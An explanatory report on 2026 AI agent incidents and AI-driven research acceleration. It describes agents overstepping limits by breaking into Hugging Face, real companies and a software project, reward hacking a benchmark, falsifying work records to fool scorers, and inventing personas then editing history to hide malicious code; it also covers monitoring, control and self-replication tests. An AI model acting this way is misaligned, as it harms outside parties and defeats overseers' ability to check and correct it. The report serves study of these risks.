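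OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the July events. Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them all apart. About 1,200 of them used the new message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. These figures exclude the notes from May and June.

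About 700 agents took part in the intrusion. After one of them showed a way in on 11 July, hundreds dropped other projects to join. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active at the time and had used the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

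The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tests, because the results would help the other agents. But some agents ignored requests to stop interfering with others' work.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that read the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as permission and carried on.

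By the end, agents had run code on 41 of the servers that host Hugging Face's live service, obtained a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and investigators could not establish why. The damage might have been greater if those agents had continued.

### Cheating on a test that nobody could pass

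The agents apparently did this to get a passing score. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

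Within hours, the agents worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without doing the task. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Most of what they did over the next few days was meant to get around that check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

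OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI instead names the search for solutions online as a main cause, although it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. This was reward hacking either way, but the cause affects how to prevent it. Keeping answers off the internet might stop an agent that is looking for solutions, but it would do little to stop one that already has the answer and is trying to learn how its scorer works.

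Some agents also practised falsifying the record of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). All were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. More elaborate falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read.

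### What OpenAI and the investigators say about the causes

OpenAI blames both its training and its precautions. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had explored systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. The scoring had rewarded some of this exploration. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a high score.

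The message-passing probably has a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams and communicate through an official tool, and it believes some agents kept communicating on tasks where they were supposed to work alone. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI pieced this together afterwards from the agents' written reasoning. The trend suggests that the rewards played a part, but it can't show how the model would have behaved under different scoring. OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed".

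OpenAI had not given these test agents the safeguards it gives customers. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions made agents compromise infrastructure less often, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it had in late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. By then it had studied the incident and improved its monitors, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June did not stop the test.

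Wijk and colleagues explain how the test led to the incident. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found the shared store, where they also found one another. They could take on large projects because OpenAI had launched so many of them at once and some had enough budget to run for days. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced agents that would behave this way.

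OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May training runs and most of the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from omissions marked in the text. They took no payment, but they write that they tried not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

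The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. Transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a while to notice, and often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch any of them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

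The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate, because they come largely from the message board itself and OpenAI's data covered more than 90% of the agents' activity there. Descriptions of what particular agents were trying to do are less certain.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company. In each test, a Claude model was given a fictional target and told it was in a simulation with no internet access. In its first account, Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with the company had left the models with internet access.

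In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious package in the main public library of software for the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used information from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

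An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually kept going, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August.

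In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. This suggests that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the model had no authorisation.

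Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents had been rare at Anthropic, but it isn't conclusive, because an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

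### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

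In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

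AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off safeguards against hacking and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

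Replays of the worst run suggest that the model itself was also a cause. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran similar replays for AISI in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when its notes were edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

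An obvious weakness of these replays is that they put no real people at risk, so a model that concluded its targets were simulated was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the reasons the model gave for this conclusion were invalid, and that it had reasoned the same way when the target was real. They advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. They also found similar results in models from other companies.

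### Meta, Google and METR's catalogue

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's incident in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). At least three developers besides OpenAI have had such incidents.

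Less dramatic cases are more common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents by June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The list covers cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, but not tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR started it for a study of the risks from agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study.

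| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously to METR | 2 |

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent exceeded its task and was deceptive in some way. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is a little less reassuring because the July transcripts contained false outputs, although the ones the investigators found were easy to spot.

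The list can't show how often agents misbehave. METR chose the 18 most interesting of its own cases from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating, and used an AI agent to search public documents for the others. Anthropic accounts for almost half of the list, which may only mean that it publishes more than its competitors. Another AI model graded how serious each incident was. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

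### Faulty tests or faulty training?

These events can be read as mistakes people made in running unusual tests. They gave agents hacking tasks, removed safeguards, and left openings to the internet, sometimes by accident. OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face case an "outlier scenario". Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later experiments also shows how much an agent's instructions and harness matter.

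The other reading is that ordinary training produced agents willing to do these things, though no one intended it. The events of May are good evidence for this, because the first agents involved were not doing hacking tasks. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried and failed to break into the shared store. The agent that left the first note, on 12 May, was trying to get a file about proteins. METR also believes that most of the incidents it took from public documents happened in real use, not in tests.

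AISI's agents all faced the same kind of challenge, which makes their results easier to compare. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the five other models in none of their 44. If the test conditions alone explained the behaviour, the rates should have been more alike. But weaker models may have been less able to go out of bounds.

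Both readings can be true. Mistakes in the tests explain why agents could reach real companies, and training may explain why they attacked them. The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI has found a trend that fits, but Anthropic could not trace its models' biased reasoning to a single cause and did not find that it became more common during training. In a replay of the Python case, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. So the problem does not inevitably grow as models improve, though 30% is still high.

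Hugging Face announced the break-in, the largest incident, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. That makes it hard to believe this incident was a publicity stunt, though the legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected one, meant to show off powerful products. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

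None of these agents was improving itself, and those in the July tests did not retrain their models or design new ones. They did store discoveries and tools on the message board for later agents to use, and this shared memory let the group do things that a single agent could not. Earlier, while the first message board was in use, OpenAI's training had changed the research model, but people had set up that training and could stop it. The incidents are therefore evidence about agents that act with little supervision, and only indirectly about recursive self-improvement.

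The known harm was limited. Hugging Face lost control of some private code and data, a company had records deleted, and strangers' computers ran a malicious package. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research systems and later paused some training. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and AISI investigated and found no resulting harm to anyone outside the test.

People stopped the attacks on Hugging Face and on the public software project, but the companies running the agents were not always the first to notice. On 17 July, four days after Hugging Face shut the intruders out, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

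## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

The companies that ran the agents in these incidents use AI to develop their next models, though none of those agents was building a better version of itself. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much faster this makes the companies, because nearly all the relevant data is private. In November 2026, after an unusually close look at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own research.

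### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list, quoted in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

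METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. This estimate is a judgement based on everything METR saw. METR says most of the staff on the project now hold this view, but considerable disagreement remains.

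### What doubled

Anthropic measures its models' progress by combining their results on many benchmarks into a single number. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed. A combined index is useful because an individual benchmark can no longer show whether models are improving once they score close to 100% on it.

Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and finds the values that best fit all the known results:

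expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here s determines how steeply scores rise with capability. If s is 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a successor two units more capable should score 88%. On an easier benchmark, where the older model already scored 88%, the successor should score 98%. Both gains correspond to the same two-unit increase on the index, though the first is 38 percentage points and the second is 10.

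METR estimates that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, explains the comparison with a made-up case in which the index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30. METR's estimate means that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. It doesn't mean that the models are twice as good or that new ones come out twice as often.

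The confidence interval covers random variation under one method of analysis. Other methods METR tried gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that rivals' models may have been improving faster than Anthropic's in the earlier period, so that some of Anthropic's recent progress was catching up. It also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

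### A jump or a faster pace?

According to Rodriguez in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that a single large improvement can look like a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain in ability. Ord calculates that, allowing for this gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

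Suppose the index used to gain 15 points a year and gained 29 in the latest year. If 8 of those points came from the bigger run, the other 21 are 1.4 times the old pace. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That weakens Ord's objection but may not remove it, because a company whose compute grows steadily can still put an unusual share of it into one model. Later models are a better test, because if Mythos was only a one-time jump, the models after it should have improved at the old pace.

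Scores from public models alone don't settle this. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Those scores are too high to fit a jump followed by a return to the old pace, so they are the best evidence against Ord's reading, but outsiders cannot test the models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that these scores are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

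Even a lasting speed-up on the index might not extend to other work, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, such as coding problems with a correct answer. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that AI has begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics, although its scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster than before.

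### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI research acceleration means how much faster AI improves because researchers use AI. The doubling METR found also includes the effects of Anthropic hiring people, gathering data and having new ideas. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the current pace would be 1.2 without AI. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives an AI research acceleration of about 1.7. The result would be about 1.2 if the overall speed-up were 1.3, and about 2.1 if it were 3. The 80% is a rough guess, and this calculation ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

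METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other explanations. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they do not explain why it has continued. The timing also suggests AI played a role, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August 2026, with people supervising, up from almost none early in the year. Employees told METR that most of the benefit still came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

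The pace changed in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part. The timing is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the case for AI as the main cause depends on the months since then and on evidence that METR could not publish.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

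There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its conclusions were also awkward for Anthropic. The company had said publicly in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was true but misleading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

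Several specialists changed their minds after reading the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and said he had been seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison between Anthropic and its rivals. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him.

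### Anthropic's own figures

Five months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published internal data in *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The data also cover how much employees produce and how well Claude does on set tasks.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts lines, not their value |
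| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times as much output with AI | People guessed their own gain |
| Open-ended coding tasks Claude completed without correction, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Making a small model's training code run faster, April 2026 | 52 times as fast, up from 3 times in May 2025 | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |

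On the last task, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude is clearly better than people at this kind of work, where someone else has set the goal and success is measured by how fast the code runs.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree.

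A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose research needs both code and other work, such as planning and reading results, and that output follows this rule:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

If s is 1/3 and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, research output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). If s is 1/2, output grows to 2.8 times its previous level. But some of the extra code may be worth less than the code people used to write by hand. If eight times as many lines were worth only three times as much, output with s at 1/3 would grow to only 1.4 times its previous level.

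Anthropic says its employees use Claude for work they would not otherwise have done, such as experimental tools and long-postponed repairs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes benefit customers, but they didn't necessarily save Anthropic four years of research, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

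When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by less than their productivity does, because experiments need compute. A researcher who thinks of ten times as many experiments can run only those that the company has chips for.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's estimate for the whole company. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't necessarily produce equal gains for the company.

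A trial METR ran in 2025 gives it good reason to be wary (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

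A task that would have taken the programmers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they thought it took 80. So they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March, their fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold. The same error would only reduce October's twelvefold figure to eightfold, so it cannot explain the whole difference from METR's estimate. Either the staff overestimated by more than the programmers in the trial did, or other limits, such as compute, offset most of their gains.

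The trial is too old to show how useful AI is now. The programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which could do far less without help than current models. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers do not trust its results. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least. The researchers also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once. The raw data pointed to a speed-up of 18% for programmers returning from the first trial and 4% for new ones, with wide margins of error. The true effect was probably larger.

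Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that might have influenced the answers. A question such as "how much more do you produce?" is also ambiguous, because the answer can include work that was worth doing only because AI made it easy. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter interpretation. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

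In *Research acceleration*, published in November, OpenAI asked its researchers something closer to this. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. This suggests that 60% of the team with agents would achieve about as much as the full team without them, which would make agents a productivity multiplier of about 1.7 (1/0.6). Someone who believed that agents made the team 12 times as productive should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 colleagues. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even in a hypothetical question. Still, the answer is much closer to METR's estimate than to the polls at Anthropic.

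### Results at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

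These rates are much lower than benchmarks would suggest. Earlier in the year, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of METR's benchmark tasks of at least 16 hours. Agents at OpenAI completed less than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks. The models and tasks were different, but the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks mislead because they include only work that a program can grade, and finds that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and the companies' own data is widening. This is a good argument against inferring real-world ability from a benchmark chart, but a weaker one against METR's assessment. METR also used evidence of how Anthropic works, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

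According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

This finding came partly from a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and partly from an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, or 1.3 times as fast. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about six months of data, a real speed-up of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Google's result is therefore compatible with both no acceleration and the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Argon scored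 above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute.

Google's leaders have described the same work more enthusiastically. In the week of the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were helping to create the next Gemini and that the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, went further at the end of November, telling the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He still considers human oversight essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

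Brin's remark doesn't contradict the October report, because AI can do much of the work on a new model without making the whole process much faster. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the report. Google has released more models in the weeks since the report, and the effect of AI may have grown in that time. But an executive's remark about products that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's is weaker evidence than a measurement, even an inconclusive one.

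### The work that people still do

All three companies say that people still decide what to work on. Anthropic says people also decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends. Google says they also design experiments and work out what has gone wrong in training. How far the speed-up can go depends heavily on whether AI can acquire this kind of judgement, which researchers often call "taste".

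Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in real research sessions. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's answer higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

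The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so beating them was easier than usual. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, and they won only about 20% of the time. If the two sets are representative of poor and good choices, the April model would do better than researchers overall only if more than about 68% of the researchers' choices were poor (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50). The improvement over time is more informative than the 64%, because every model faced the same 129 cases.

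In Anthropic's most ambitious experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model could reach 80 when trained on correct answers, a result of 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

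The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, assuming ordinary working weeks, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent is better per hour. But companies can buy more agent hours much more easily than they can hire researchers. A more serious limitation is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which let the agents try many ideas and keep whatever scored best.

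Few research problems have such a reliable score. Without one, someone has to decide whether a result is real and worth building on, and AI has added to that work. Anthropic's employees now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

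## Can AI systems expand without people deciding it?

The AI that helps with research inside these companies runs on computers that people chose to buy, and almost all growth in AI still depends on such choices. An agent can also expand if its owner lets it start other agents or spend money. In principle, a system could copy itself to new computers against its operator's wishes. AI models have done parts of this in simplified tests when researchers told them to, but there is no known case of a system doing all of it outside a test.

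### Growth that people choose

The world's AI compute more than triples each year, and people approve the chip purchases. People also decide to use agents more, as when Google's staff hand more of their code changes over to agents.

Competition can make this growth hard to stop even though people choose each step. Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year. Either company could double its compute at a cost of $3 billion a year, and if the other added no compute, it would take $5 billion of the other's sales.

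| | Rival stands still | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| Company stands still | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Company expands | $12 billion | $7 billion |

Each company earns more by expanding, whatever its rival does, so both expand and each ends up with $7 billion instead of $10 billion. An agreement or law that stopped both from expanding would leave them better off, but neither gains by stopping alone. The example leaves out new customers, who would give the companies a reason to expand even without a rival.

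Competition can also push people to hand over decisions to AI, and they could lose control this way even if no AI system resisted them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI until those decisions are too complex or opaque to oversee.

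### Growth that people delegate

An owner can approve a rule without foreseeing how much growth it allows. If an agent may start five helpers, and each helper may start five more, four rounds can produce 780 helpers (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). A cap on the total number of agents, or on their combined spending, would prevent this.

Agents are also getting more ways to move money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public finance connectors, programs that let an AI model use outside services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents make transactions such as transfers and trades, rather than only read data. The institute did not check that the connectors worked as advertised, and the listings don't show how many people used them.

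*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) reports that people have begun using agents such as OpenClaw for trading and freelance work. It argues that agents could soon be able to pay for and extend their own operation.

Early attempts to let AI run a business have gone badly. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a company called Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

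An agent may also go beyond what its owner has delegated. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular paid account to reach an older AI model, but the account had run out of credit. To finish the task, the agent searched online for a free AI model and used that instead, reasoning that the scorer would check only its answers.

### Copying without permission

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. To keep doing this against its operator's wishes, it would need four things. RepliBench, a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests simplified versions of them:

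1. **Its own model files.** The tests measure whether an agent can obtain a model's weights.
2. **Compute.** One task is to buy computing time from a cloud provider.
3. **Money.** One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require.
4. **Persistence.** The tests measure whether an agent can get a copy running on new compute and keep its access.

The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were good at obtaining compute and money but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. The UK AI Security Institute thought they were unlikely to replicate in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to do so without being told to.

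An average score is a poor guide to whether a system can complete the whole sequence, because every step has to work. If a system had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time (0.6^4). At 90% per step, it would succeed 66% of the time. Retrying would improve its chances, unless a failed attempt alerted someone. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world.

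A later test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, measured a sequence from start to finish. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Palisade told models on a controlled network to break into another computer and copy themselves there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that over 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Both companies keep their models' weights private, so these models presumably copied another model's files instead of their own.

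Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, believes we are quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" because the researchers had planted weaknesses for the models to find. The planted weaknesses are a good reason not to expect 81% against a well-defended company, but they don't explain the increase, since the older models faced the same kind of test.

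### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

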